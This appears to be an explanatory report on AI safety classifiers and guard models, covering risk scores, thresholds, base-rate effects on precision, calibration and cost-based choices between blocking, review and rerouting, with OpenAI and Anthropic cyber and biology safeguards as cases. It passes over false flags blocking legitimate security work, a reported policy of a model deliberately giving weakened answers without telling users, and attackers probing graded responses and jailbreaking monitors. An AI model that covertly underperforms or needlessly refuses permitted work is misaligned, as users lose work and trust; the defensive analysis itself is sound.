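# Continuous risk scores and hard blocking in AI safety classifiers

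## Scores, thresholds and the rarity of harmful traffic

An AI safety classifier is a program that judges whether the messages between a user and a language model are harmful. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers because people find wordings, called jailbreaks, that can get a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Many current classifiers are themselves language models fine-tuned for this job. Researchers call them guard models, and Meta's Llama Guard series is a prominent example. Most classifiers compute a numerical score before giving a verdict. The operator can use that score to decide which exchanges to examine more closely, or can immediately convert it to "allow" or "block".

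### What a classifier reads and returns

Guard models do two jobs, which *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls prompt classification and response classification. In prompt classification, the guard model reads only the user's message. In response classification, it reads the message and the chatbot's answer, and judges the answer. The two verdicts on one exchange can differ, because the chatbot may refuse a harmful question or give a dangerous answer to one that looks innocent.

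Some classifiers take in more than this. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a moderation service that also accepts images and, where a chatbot calls outside tools, covers the arguments and outputs of those calls. Even a full exchange (a message and its answer) may not reveal a risk, because the signs can be scattered across messages in an otherwise ordinary conversation, as OpenAI noted in a 2026 post about sensitive conversations. An operator therefore has to decide early whether to count messages, exchanges, conversations or users. The figures below count exchanges.

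OpenAI's service returns one overall flag, a yes or no for each category of harm (harassment, self-harm, violence and so on), and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, where a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs there. In one example from the documentation, a single frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. That score is reasonable, but it doesn't determine whether the picture should be blocked. A chatbot's refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses. OpenAI therefore advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

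A risk score is a number that a classifier gives an item. Some scores rise with the severity of the potential harm, but below, a higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful. A threshold is the score at or above which the operator takes a stated action. A hard block is an automatic refusal whenever the score reaches one fixed threshold, with no review or milder response.

Any classifier that outputs a risk score can be used for hard blocking by applying a threshold and discarding the score. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built small classifiers that give each prompt seven scores, one per category of harm, with a threshold of 0.5 for each. To measure how often harmful prompts get through, they counted a prompt as blocked if any score crossed its threshold. This rule treats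 a prompt whose highest score is 0.51 the same as one at 0.99, and a prompt at 0.49 the same as one at 0.01. The classifiers' output lists scores only for the categories that crossed the threshold, so a downstream system can still tell 0.51 from 0.99, but not 0.49 from 0.01.

### One day of traffic

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are benign. The base rate, or prevalence, of harmful exchanges is then 0.1%.

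The figure is invented but plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates are only a guide to the order of magnitude, because they concern people in distress rather than people seeking to do harm, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. An estimated 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, which is three times the share of messages even though the definition is narrower.

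Three quantities describe how a classifier does at a given threshold:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful exchanges that it flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign exchanges that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful.

Recall and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the number of harmful exchanges that the classifier flagged. The denominator is the number of all harmful exchanges for recall and the number of all flagged exchanges for precision.

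Now let the operator of the chatbot consider two thresholds on the same risk score, a low one (A) and a higher one (B).

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful exchanges flagged, of 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
| Benign exchanges flagged, of 999,000 | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 50% |

Threshold A catches 80% of harmful exchanges (its recall) and flags only 1% of benign ones (its FPR), but about twelve of every thirteen exchanges it flags are benign. As a hard block, it would refuse almost 10,000 benign exchanges a day to stop 800 harmful ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

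Accuracy, the share of all exchanges judged correctly, is nearly useless here. A classifier that never flags anything is right about all 999,000 benign exchanges, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Threshold A has an accuracy of 99.0%, so by this measure it looks worse than having no classifier.

The two thresholds also divide the day's traffic into three bands. Half of the roughly 1,000 exchanges above B are harmful. Between A and B, 300 exchanges are harmful and about 9,490 are benign, so about 3% of that band is harmful. Below A, 200 exchanges are harmful and some 989,000 are benign, a rate of 0.02%. A hard block at A treats the top and middle bands identically, although an exchange in the top band is about sixteen times as likely to be harmful. A hard block at B lets through both the middle and bottom bands, even though harm is about 150 times as common in the middle band.

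### Why precision depends on the traffic

The precision of a threshold follows from three numbers. Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, and take N exchanges. Of these, πN are harmful, and the classifier flags a share R of them, which makes πRN. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and the classifier flags a share F of them, which makes (1 − π)FN. Precision is the harmful flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

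precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For threshold A this gives 0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.01), or 7.4%. For B it gives 50%.

On a test set of 10,000 exchanges, half of them harmful, threshold A would flag 4,000 of the 5,000 harmful exchanges and 50 of the 5,000 benign ones. Its precision would be 4,000 out of 4,050, or 98.8%. The classifier, threshold, recall and FPR are the same as before. Only π, the share of exchanges that are harmful, has changed, from 0.001 to 0.5.

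It may help to put the formula in terms of odds, that is, the number of harmful flags for every benign flag:

harmful flags : benign flags = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The ratio R/F, which is 80 for threshold A and 1,000 for threshold B, depends on the classifier and its threshold, while π/(1 − π) depends on the traffic. In a half-harmful test set, π/(1 − π) is 1, so threshold A produces 80 correct flags for each false one. In the running example it is 1/999, so A produces about 0.08 correct flags for each false one. The two thresholds have similar precision on the half-harmful test set, 98.8% for A and 99.9% for B, but B is almost seven times as precise as A on the running example's traffic.

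This matters because most test sets don't resemble real traffic. Among the public sets that Liu and colleagues used to test guard models, XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts out of 450, the WildGuardMix prompts are 44% unsafe, and the SafeRLHF sample is exactly half unsafe. SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain no safe prompts, so any classifier that flags at least one prompt has 100% precision on them. ToxicChat, which consists of prompts that people typed into a public demonstration chatbot, has the smallest unsafe share at 12.7%, but this is still over a hundred times the base rate in the running example. Threshold A would reach 92% precision on it.

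Test designers have a good reason to balance harmful and benign items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) drew about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks and balanced them this way because a test made only of harmful items rewards a model for flagging everything. A balanced set is also an efficient way to measure recall and FPR, since each is calculated from one class alone and does not depend on the mix. Test results for recall and FPR can therefore apply to a deployment, provided that the harmful and benign items in the test resemble those in the traffic. Precision does depend on the mix, so it has to be recalculated for the deployment with the formula.

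Cruz Filho and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 8B on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. It had a recall of 73.6%, an FPR of 4.8% and a precision of 99.3%. Based on precision figures like this one, they write that almost nothing the models block is harmless, which is true on a benchmark where 91% of the prompts are harmful. If the same recall and FPR held in the running example, the model would flag 736 harmful exchanges and about 48,000 benign ones, a precision of 1.5%. The FPR on everyday traffic is probably lower, because the harmless prompts were deliberately weighted towards ones that resemble violations, but the benchmark cannot show how much lower. The 600 harmless prompts are also too few to confirm an FPR as low as that of threshold B, which would produce an average of 0.3 false alarms among them. When most prompts are harmful, even a large difference in FPR barely changes precision.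 A second classifier, DistilBERT, had an FPR of 10.3%, more than twice that of Llama Guard, and its precision was still 98.6%.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbot developers did. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 0.002%. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, precision is about 67%, meaning that two thirds of the alarms are genuine. Lowering recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in a thousand, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that point.

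Axelsson's conclusion that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor also holds for the chatbot. Perfect recall at threshold A would raise precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%, while halving the FPR instead would raise it to 13.8%. When one exchange in a thousand is harmful, no classifier with an FPR above about 0.1% can reach a precision of one half, even with perfect recall. Such low rates are hard to achieve. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, a 2022 review that revisited Axelsson's argument two decades later, found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised false alarms on roughly one benign event in a hundred, and that one in a thousand was a rare exception. The same arithmetic applies to guard models, though the intrusion detectors' error rates do not.

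People misjudge this even when they have all the numbers. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, which Axelsson admits surprised him too. OpenAI uses the same comparison to explain why its detection of distress has to tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall.

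### Ranking and calibration

Recall, FPR and precision all describe a score after someone has chosen a threshold. Two further properties belong to the score itself.

Ranking is how reliably harmful exchanges score above benign ones, whatever the absolute values. One measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. In a calibrated classifier, about 80% of the exchanges scored 0.8 are harmful. In symbols, P(harmful | score = s) = s for every score s that the classifier gives.

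A good score need not have both properties, and having one does not guarantee the other. Here are ten exchanges, two of them harmful, as two different classifiers might score them.

| Exchange | Truth | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 3 | benign | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 4 | benign | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 5 | benign | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 6 | benign | 0.94 | 0.20 |
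| 7 | benign | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 8 | benign | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 9 | benign | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 10 | benign | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Classifier 1 ranks the exchanges perfectly. It scores both harmful exchanges above all eight benign ones, so a reviewer with time for only the top two would find both. But its calibration is very poor. If the scores are read as probabilities, they add up to 9.45 expected harmful exchanges, when there are actually two. A hard block at 0.5 would refuse all ten exchanges, including the eight benign ones.

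Classifier 2 is perfectly calibrated on these ten exchanges because it gives each a score of 0.20 and 20% of them are harmful. The scores can be used to estimate correctly how many exchanges are harmful, but they don't help a reviewer who has time for only two decide which to read. A hard block at 0.5 would stop none of the ten.

Classifier 2's fault is more serious than Classifier 1's. An operator with some labelled examples can repair Classifier 1 by remapping its scores, for instance by changing every score of 0.98 or higher to 1 and every lower score to 0. Remapping cannot help Classifier 2, because ten identical scores stay identical whatever number replaces them.

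Real models show the same separation. Hu fitted a single correction to each of six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. It cut their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0, and it left the order of the items and every verdict as they were. Good calibration did not guarantee useful ordering either. Of the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, against 0.168 for Gemma-2-9B. But when Hu set aside the half of the items with the lowest confidence, as if for human review, OLMo was still wrong on 24.7% of the rest and Gemma on only 8.4%. (Hu orders items by confidence in the verdict, safe or unsafe, and not by risk of harm, so this is a cousin of ranking in the sense used here.)

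Calibration, unlike ranking, also depends on how common harmful exchanges are in the traffic. If a score is calibrated on the chatbot's million exchanges, its average over all of them must equal the base rate, 0.001, and its average over the 10,790 exchanges that threshold A flags must equal the precision there, 0.074. A guard model that scores most of those 10,790 exchanges above 0.9 is badly calibrated for this traffic, even if it ranks them well and was well calibrated on a test set that was half harmful.

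## Choosing what a score should trigger

At threshold A, the classifier would block almost 10,000 benign exchanges a day. At threshold B, it would let 500 harmful ones through. The operator has to decide how bad each kind of error is, because the classifier's properties don't determine that. If the score is a calibrated probability, the operator can then calculate the right threshold.

### Allow or block

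Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_false the cost of blocking a benign exchange, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the exchange is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Allowing is a mistake only if the exchange is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper action when

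(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

or, solving for p,

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This is the simplest case of a method in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which assigns a loss to each combination of prediction and true class, then chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss.

If the operator judges a miss to be 20 times as bad as a false block (C_false = 1, C_miss = 20), the cut-off is 1/21, or 0.048, and the operator should refuse an exchange that is 95% likely to be benign. Of 21 exchanges exactly at the cut-off, one on average is harmful. Allowing them all gives a loss of 20 from the one miss, and blocking them all gives the same loss, 1 for each of the 20 benign exchanges. A threshold of 0.5, which Cruz Filho and colleagues used for every category of harm, is right for calibrated scores only if the two errors are equally bad.

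In the running example, about half of the exchanges above threshold B are harmful, so the operator should block them. Only 3% of those between A and B are harmful, which is below the 4.8% at which blocking becomes worthwhile, so the operator should allow them. Blocking at B also gives the lower total loss for the day. If a miss counts as 20 and a false block as 1, blocking at B gives a loss of 10,500, with 10,000 from 500 misses and 500 from false blocks, while blocking at A gives almost 14,000. Blocking at A becomes the better choice once a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as a false block.

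### Sending some exchanges to a person

Now give the operator a third action, which is to hold the exchange until a person has read it. Call the cost of this r, covering the reviewer's time and the user's wait, and assume for the moment that the reviewer never errs. Review then costs r whatever p is. Allowing is cheaper than review when p × C_miss < r, and blocking is cheaper than review when (1 − p) × C_false < r. So there are two cut-offs:

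allow if p < r / C_miss

block if p > 1 − r / C_false

With r = 0.2 and the same error costs as before, the operator should allow exchanges with p below 0.01, block those with p above 0.8, and review everything in between. Here are the expected costs at four values of p.

| p | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | allow |
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.20 | review |
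| 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | review |
| 0.90 | 18.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | block |

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an item. Engineers still call this the reject option, though "reject" here does not mean refusing a user. In Chow's cost model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises it, the classifier abstains when the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining. The two cut-offs above apply this rule to two errors of unequal cost. At p = 0.048, allowing and blocking have the same expected cost, 0.95, so if review costs more than that, the middle band disappears.

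If a perfect reviewer reads all 10,790 exchanges above threshold A in the running example, the reading costs about 2,160 and the 200 misses below A cost 4,000. The total is about 6,160, compared with 10,500 for the hard block at B. But at one minute per exchange, the team would have to do about 180 hours of reading a day.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that the reviewer catches a share h of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks a share m of benign ones. Review then costs r + p(1 − h) × C_miss + (1 − p)m × C_false, and the cut-offs become

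lower cut-off = (r + m × C_false) / (h × C_miss + m × C_false)

upper cut-off = ((1 − m) × C_false − r) / ((1 − m) × C_false + (1 − h) × C_miss)

For a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 5% of benign ones, the review band shrinks from 0.01–0.8 to 0.014–0.25. It shrinks almost entirely at the upper end, because each harmful exchange that the reviewer passes costs 20. With this reviewer, the operator should block everything above threshold B instead of reviewing it. Blocking costs 500, while review would cost 1,225, made up of 200 for the reading, 1,000 for the 50 harmful exchanges the reviewer misses and 25 for the benign ones wrongly blocked.

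The same calculation applies to a milder automatic response that needs no reviewer, such as handing the exchange to a weaker model. A benign user loses 0.25 by getting a poorer answer, and a harmful user gets a tenth of the help, which reduces the loss from 20 to 2. This response has a lower expected loss than either allowing or blocking when p is between 0.014 and 0.27.

### Probabilities or just an order

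All these cut-offs apply to p, so a classifier whose scores run too high puts exchanges in the wrong band, however well it ranks them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of Chow's rule, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate reject threshold for each class and reported an improvement on satellite-type images from several sensors.

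In the previous section's ten-exchange example, Classifier 1 ranked the exchanges perfectly but scored them all above 0.8, so the three-action rule blocks all ten. The total loss is 8, one for each benign exchange. Classifier 2 was calibrated and scored every exchange 0.20, so the rule sends all ten to review, for a total loss of 2.

With a fixed review quota, the result reverses and Classifier 1 is more useful, because only the order of the scores determines which exchanges get reviewed. A team that reads the 1,000 highest-scoring exchanges each day will read the same 1,000 if someone squares or halves all the scores.

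Filling the quota by score alone treats every harmful exchange as about equally bad. If one kind of miss is a hundred times as bad as another, the team should rank by p × C_miss, which again requires probabilities. The team also can't tell from a ranking whether 1,000 is a sensible quota. In the example above with a perfect reviewer, review is worthwhile as long as the next exchange in the queue has at least a 1% chance of being harmful. An operator needs calibrated scores or labelled samples to find where the chance drops below 1%.

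### OpenAI's graded response to cyber requests

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent Codex and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an example of why a simple block works badly for cybersecurity requests. A request to find vulnerabilities in some code may come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them. Even an excellent classifier would have to give such a request a middling probability of misuse, because the text does not show the sender's intent.

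OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor in which a fast classifier picks out cybersecurity content and a reasoning model sorts it into categories. "Low risk dual use" covers educational and ordinary security work. "High risk dual use" covers activities such as complex exploitation and large-scale scanning, and "harmful actions" covers malware, credential theft and similar actions against other people's systems. So the response depends on the severity category and the account's record as well as the likelihood of harm. OpenAI mentions thresholds but gives no numbers, and it describes no explicit cost calculation.

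The company said it tuned the monitor to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible at the expense of precision. On test examples the company had chosen for their difficulty, the reasoning model had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision for prompts, and 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision for responses. About three of every four flagged responses in that set were false alarms. The set contained many past failures and borderline cases, so precision on ordinary Codex traffic could be better or worse. Still, if a monitor like this refused everything it flagged, much of what it refused would be legitimate work.

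OpenAI first chose to reroute high-risk traffic. According to its *Cyber Safety* documentation, automated monitors send this traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber capability. At first the checks could apply to a whole account, and users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity. OpenAI said it planned to check single requests instead in most cases. It also used a slower process, which the system card calls actor-level enforcement. Flagged sessions add to an account's record, and experts review some of the high-risk cases. The company may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

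For GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI added a delay. According to an OpenAI help page, certain requests about cybersecurity or biology trigger an additional automated check while the user waits. The response then either continues or is replaced by a notice that the content can't be shown. OpenAI may offer users who don't want to wait a retry with a faster, less capable model, and it says that this control never switches models silently. If an account has sent many risky requests recently, the check may temporarily run on all its requests to the affected models, even unrelated ones.

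Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) face a blunter response. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers models up to GPT-6 Cyber, says that OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes a threshold. If the customer labels each end user with an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user responsible for the activity, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access. Customers who believe they were limited wrongly can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

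Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, security professionals who verify their identity and the nature of their work get a more permissive classifier. In an example from *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for working code that demonstrates a published vulnerability, to check that a repair holds. With default access, GPT-5.5 flags the chat or offers only defensive help. With trusted access, it writes the code. If the user then asks it to try the exploit on a live target, ordinary trusted access yields only defensive advice. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, carries out that request.

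Trusted access makes sense under the cost rule, although OpenAI doesn't put it that way. Vetting changes p. If the odds of misuse are ten times lower among vetted users, a request that has a 5% chance of being harmful when a stranger sends it has about a 0.5% chance when a vetted user does, which moves it from the review band to the allow band. Refusing a defender testing a repair may also do more harm than refusing a curious hobbyist, and a higher C_false raises the threshold for blocking. An attacker may still pass the vetting, which OpenAI lists among the remaining risks.

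### False flags on legitimate work

Within a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's launch in February, a Hacker News user posted a log of a session in which GPT-5.2 had answered instead (*Ask HN*, 2026). The user had noticed only because the replies became slower and felt different, and wrote that the switch happened again after identity verification. On launch day, OpenAI had warned that while it was still calibrating its monitors, they might affect developers and security professionals. It had not yet added a rerouting notice to every version of Codex, but a user in its forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a plan to do so.

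*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, counted at least ten substantial reports of false flags on the project's public issue tracker between April and July. Users said they were flagged during routine system administration, maintenance of their own code and authorised defensive work. One reported that false flags had blocked even the verification for trusted access. An earlier post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), describes a user who was flagged in April while rearranging a user interface. It quotes an OpenAI collaborator who replied that the report would help the company tune its classifier.

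Ten reports on an issue tracker can't establish a false positive rate, because the people who file them are the ones who were wrongly flagged, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many sessions ran without trouble. OpenAI expected its measures to affect a very small portion of traffic. The reports are compatible with that expectation, because a small share of all traffic may be a large share of security professionals' work, which most resembles an attack.

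OpenAI's system card says that false flags also increase the volume of automated and human review, which can delay the detection of truly malicious users. The cost rule treats r as constant, but in practice r rises as the review queue grows, because each needless review delays the ones after it.

### Anthropic's fallback models

Anthropic uses a simpler arrangement. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

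When a biology classifier flags a request to the previous model, Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead (Opus 4.8 at the launch in June, Opus 5 by August). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls such requests "blocked", but this report classes this as a graded response with a single threshold, because the user still gets an answer. For API developers, the outcome depends on their settings. A guide from Anthropic says that the API returns a refusal when a classifier blocks a request, and it recommends setting up an automatic fallback to the older model.

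Anthropic also tried limiting Fable 5's help without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would answer requests about building advanced language models, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or admit that it won't. Within days, the company apologised and changed the policy. According to its announcement, recorded by the programmer Simon Willison, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity.

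### The case for a hard block

A plain refusal at one fixed threshold may look crude beside these alternatives, but there are serious arguments for it. Some of them support automatic responses in general, not just refusal.

Speed limits which responses a score can usefully trigger. A chatbot streams its answer as it writes, and a person can't review it in the second or two before the user reads it. Later review may catch the next attempt, but the user has already seen the first answer. Most live chats therefore can't rely on human review for protection, though they can still use automatic responses other than blocking. Rerouting is immediate, and OpenAI's additional check makes the user wait. A delay is harder to accept in a voice conversation, or for an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a row, so a refusal may be the only practical way to intervene in those cases.

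Many operators also have no reviewers. A small company that runs one open model can't read 10,790 exchanges a day, and a queue that nobody reads is worse than a block, because held exchanges wait forever or go through unchecked. OpenAI similarly advises developers of cyber agents to deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous ones for a person to approve, and "fail closed" when review is unavailable. This is the three-action rule, with blocking as the default when the middle action fails. But a company without reviewers may be able to ask the user a clarifying question or give general information without the dangerous details. It needs a hard block only for exchanges where neither would be safe enough.

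Privacy is another reason to block requests rather than send them for human review. For a person to review a conversation, the operator must store it and let a stranger read it, and some customers forbid both. A classifier can refuse a request without storing anything. For API customers whose contracts prevent it from retaining data, OpenAI adds checks that can stop a single request with an error, even in the middle of a streamed response. It still limits suspicious users and organisations among these customers, so a ban on retention does not rule out account-level measures. In September, Anthropic announced safeguards for businesses that it says protect data as well as zero retention does while still letting it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If that works as Anthropic claims, the privacy argument is weaker. Either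 way, it is an argument against human review and not against rerouting, which needs no human reader.

A fixed threshold also gives everyone whose request scores 0.9 the same refusal, and an auditor can check the rule. Reviewers are less consistent, and OpenAI concedes that even experts with a shared set of categories may disagree about edge cases. Trusted access goes further and gives different people different answers to the same words. This is a fair complaint against discretion, but an operator can apply two published cut-offs just as uniformly as one. A uniform threshold can still treat people unequally. If defensive work tends to score high because it shares its vocabulary with attacks, security engineers will be refused far more often than poets.

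Graded responses also give an attacker more information per attempt than a hard block does. An attacker who gets a full answer to one wording, a weaker model's answer to the next and a refusal to a third learns which changes brought the request closer to being refused. With a hard block, the attacker can still vary the wording until a refusal turns into an answer, and OpenAI's tests suggest that this is often enough. Testers spent 1,375 hours on a version of Codex whose monitor blocked high-risk prompts and responses outright, and they found six jailbreaks that worked on all of a set of six harmful prompts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about ten hours of manual work to build a jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI did not run the same tests against graded responses, so the results don't show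 how much more the grades would help an attacker.

An operator could hide the grades, as Anthropic did with its invisible safeguard, but then honest users can't tell a bad answer from a deliberately weakened one. Counting attempts seems a better defence. An attacker who has to probe the boundary 200 times leaves a record of each attempt, and account-level enforcement can act on those records if the attempts come from one account. Counting works equally well behind a hard block, so an operator can use both.

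The strongest argument concerns irreversible harm. If a miss could contribute to a biological weapon, 20 is far too low a value for C_miss. Raising it to 2,000, which is still modest, lowers the blocking threshold to 0.05%. An operator would then refuse a whole topic if more than about one in two thousand requests were malicious. Anthropic made a similar choice, though it published no such figures. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most people who asked them meant no harm, and justified this on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. It argued that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

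Higher stakes also narrow the range of scores where alternatives to refusal are worth using. When a miss carried a loss of 20, a reviewer who misses one harmful exchange in ten could handle anything up to p = 0.25. When the loss is 2,000, the operator should block everything above p = 0.004 without sending it to the reviewer. The same holds for a weaker model that gives a malicious user a tenth of the help.

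The drawback is a large number of false blocks. In August, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests after the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, the great majority of the earlier fallbacks affected requests that the company was willing to allow once it could distinguish them from harmful and dual-use ones. Those users still got an answer from another model, Opus 5, because Anthropic judged that it could help a malicious user less than Fable 5 could. If a fallback model gave no dangerous help, switching to it would be better than refusing at every value of p, because it would prevent just as much harm and inconvenience benign users less. A hard block is better when the operator has no such model, or when the weaker model can still give dangerous help.

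## Producing a score and knowing what it means

The cost rule uses two quantities, the probability that an exchange is harmful (p) and how bad it would be to let a harmful exchange through (C_miss). A classifier that returns a single number could be estimating either one. A score of 0.6 might mean a 60% chance that the exchange breaks the operator's policy, or that the harm is moderately severe.

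### Likely harm and grave harm

Suppose the operator again rates the harm of blocking a benign exchange as 1. On that scale, the operator rates letting a mild insult through as 0.02 and helping someone build a biological weapon as 2,000.

| Exchange | p | C_miss | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mild insult | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | allow |
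| A request for laboratory steps that could serve a weapon | 0.02 | 2,000 | 40 | 0.98 | block |
| A homework question about how a disease spreads | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 1.00 | allow |

The operator should allow the insult, which almost certainly breaks a rule, and block the laboratory request, which is 98% likely to be innocent. No probability threshold can do both, because any threshold low enough to block the laboratory request also blocks the insult. A severity threshold fails too, because it can't separate the laboratory request from the homework question. An operator that can use milder responses might answer the insult with a reminder to be civil, but that wouldn't be a suitable response to the laboratory request.

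Ranking a review queue by p × C_miss still makes sense, but the product doesn't show how likely or how severe the harm is. A score of 40 may be a 2% chance of a catastrophe or the certainty of a much smaller harm, and a reviewer has to work out what the user wants only in the first case. It is better to store both numbers and multiply them when needed.

Some commercial filters return both a probability and a severity. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, the filters give each response both scores in each of four categories of harm, and either score can be high while the other is low. In one sample output, a blocked response has a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content (which Google labels high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium). Developers can block on probability alone or on both scores, in which case the filter blocks a response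 when either score reaches the chosen level. The cost rule would instead weigh the two scores against each other. To use it, a developer has to switch off the automatic blocking, which Google doesn't let everyone do, and apply their own rule to the returned scores.

### Normalising the answer tokens

The commonest way to get a number from a guard model is to look at how it arrived at its one-word verdict. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. Write z_unsafe and z_safe for the logits of the two possible verdicts. Then

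p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The score depends only on the difference between the logits. If they are equal, the score is 0.5. If the "unsafe" logit is higher by 1, the score is 0.73, and if it is higher by 5, the score is 0.993.

This score takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the logits anyway, and it is fine-grained enough to rank a million exchanges. It estimates the probability that the label "unsafe" applies under the policy in the model's training data, but guard models tend to be overconfident, so it may not match the observed frequency. If the training data contained only the two labels, it gave the model no direct signal about severity, so a blatant but petty insult may score 0.999 while a vague hint at mass murder scores 0.6.

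The formula also ignores every other token. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 1%, "safe" 0.1%, and nearly all the rest to the first word of an apology. The formula returns 0.91, although the model was about to apologize instead of classifying. An operator can guard against this by logging the combined probability of the two verdicts and distrusting the score when that probability is small.

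The score can also depend on arbitrary details of the prompt. In Hu's tests of six general-purpose models, the models answered A to flag an item and B to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters but kept the same items and policy, Gemma-2-9B's false positive rate on a set of moral judgements fell from 26% to 4%, and the share of harmful items it missed rose from 6% to 46%. An operator should fix the wording and the order of the options before choosing a threshold, and choose the threshold again if either changes.

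When a guard model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the operator reads the logits after the reasoning, which has often pushed the score towards 0 or 1. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. OpenAI doesn't reveal them for gpt-5.4-mini, one of Hu's reference models, so the only measure available was the confidence the model stated in words.

### Asking the model how sure it is

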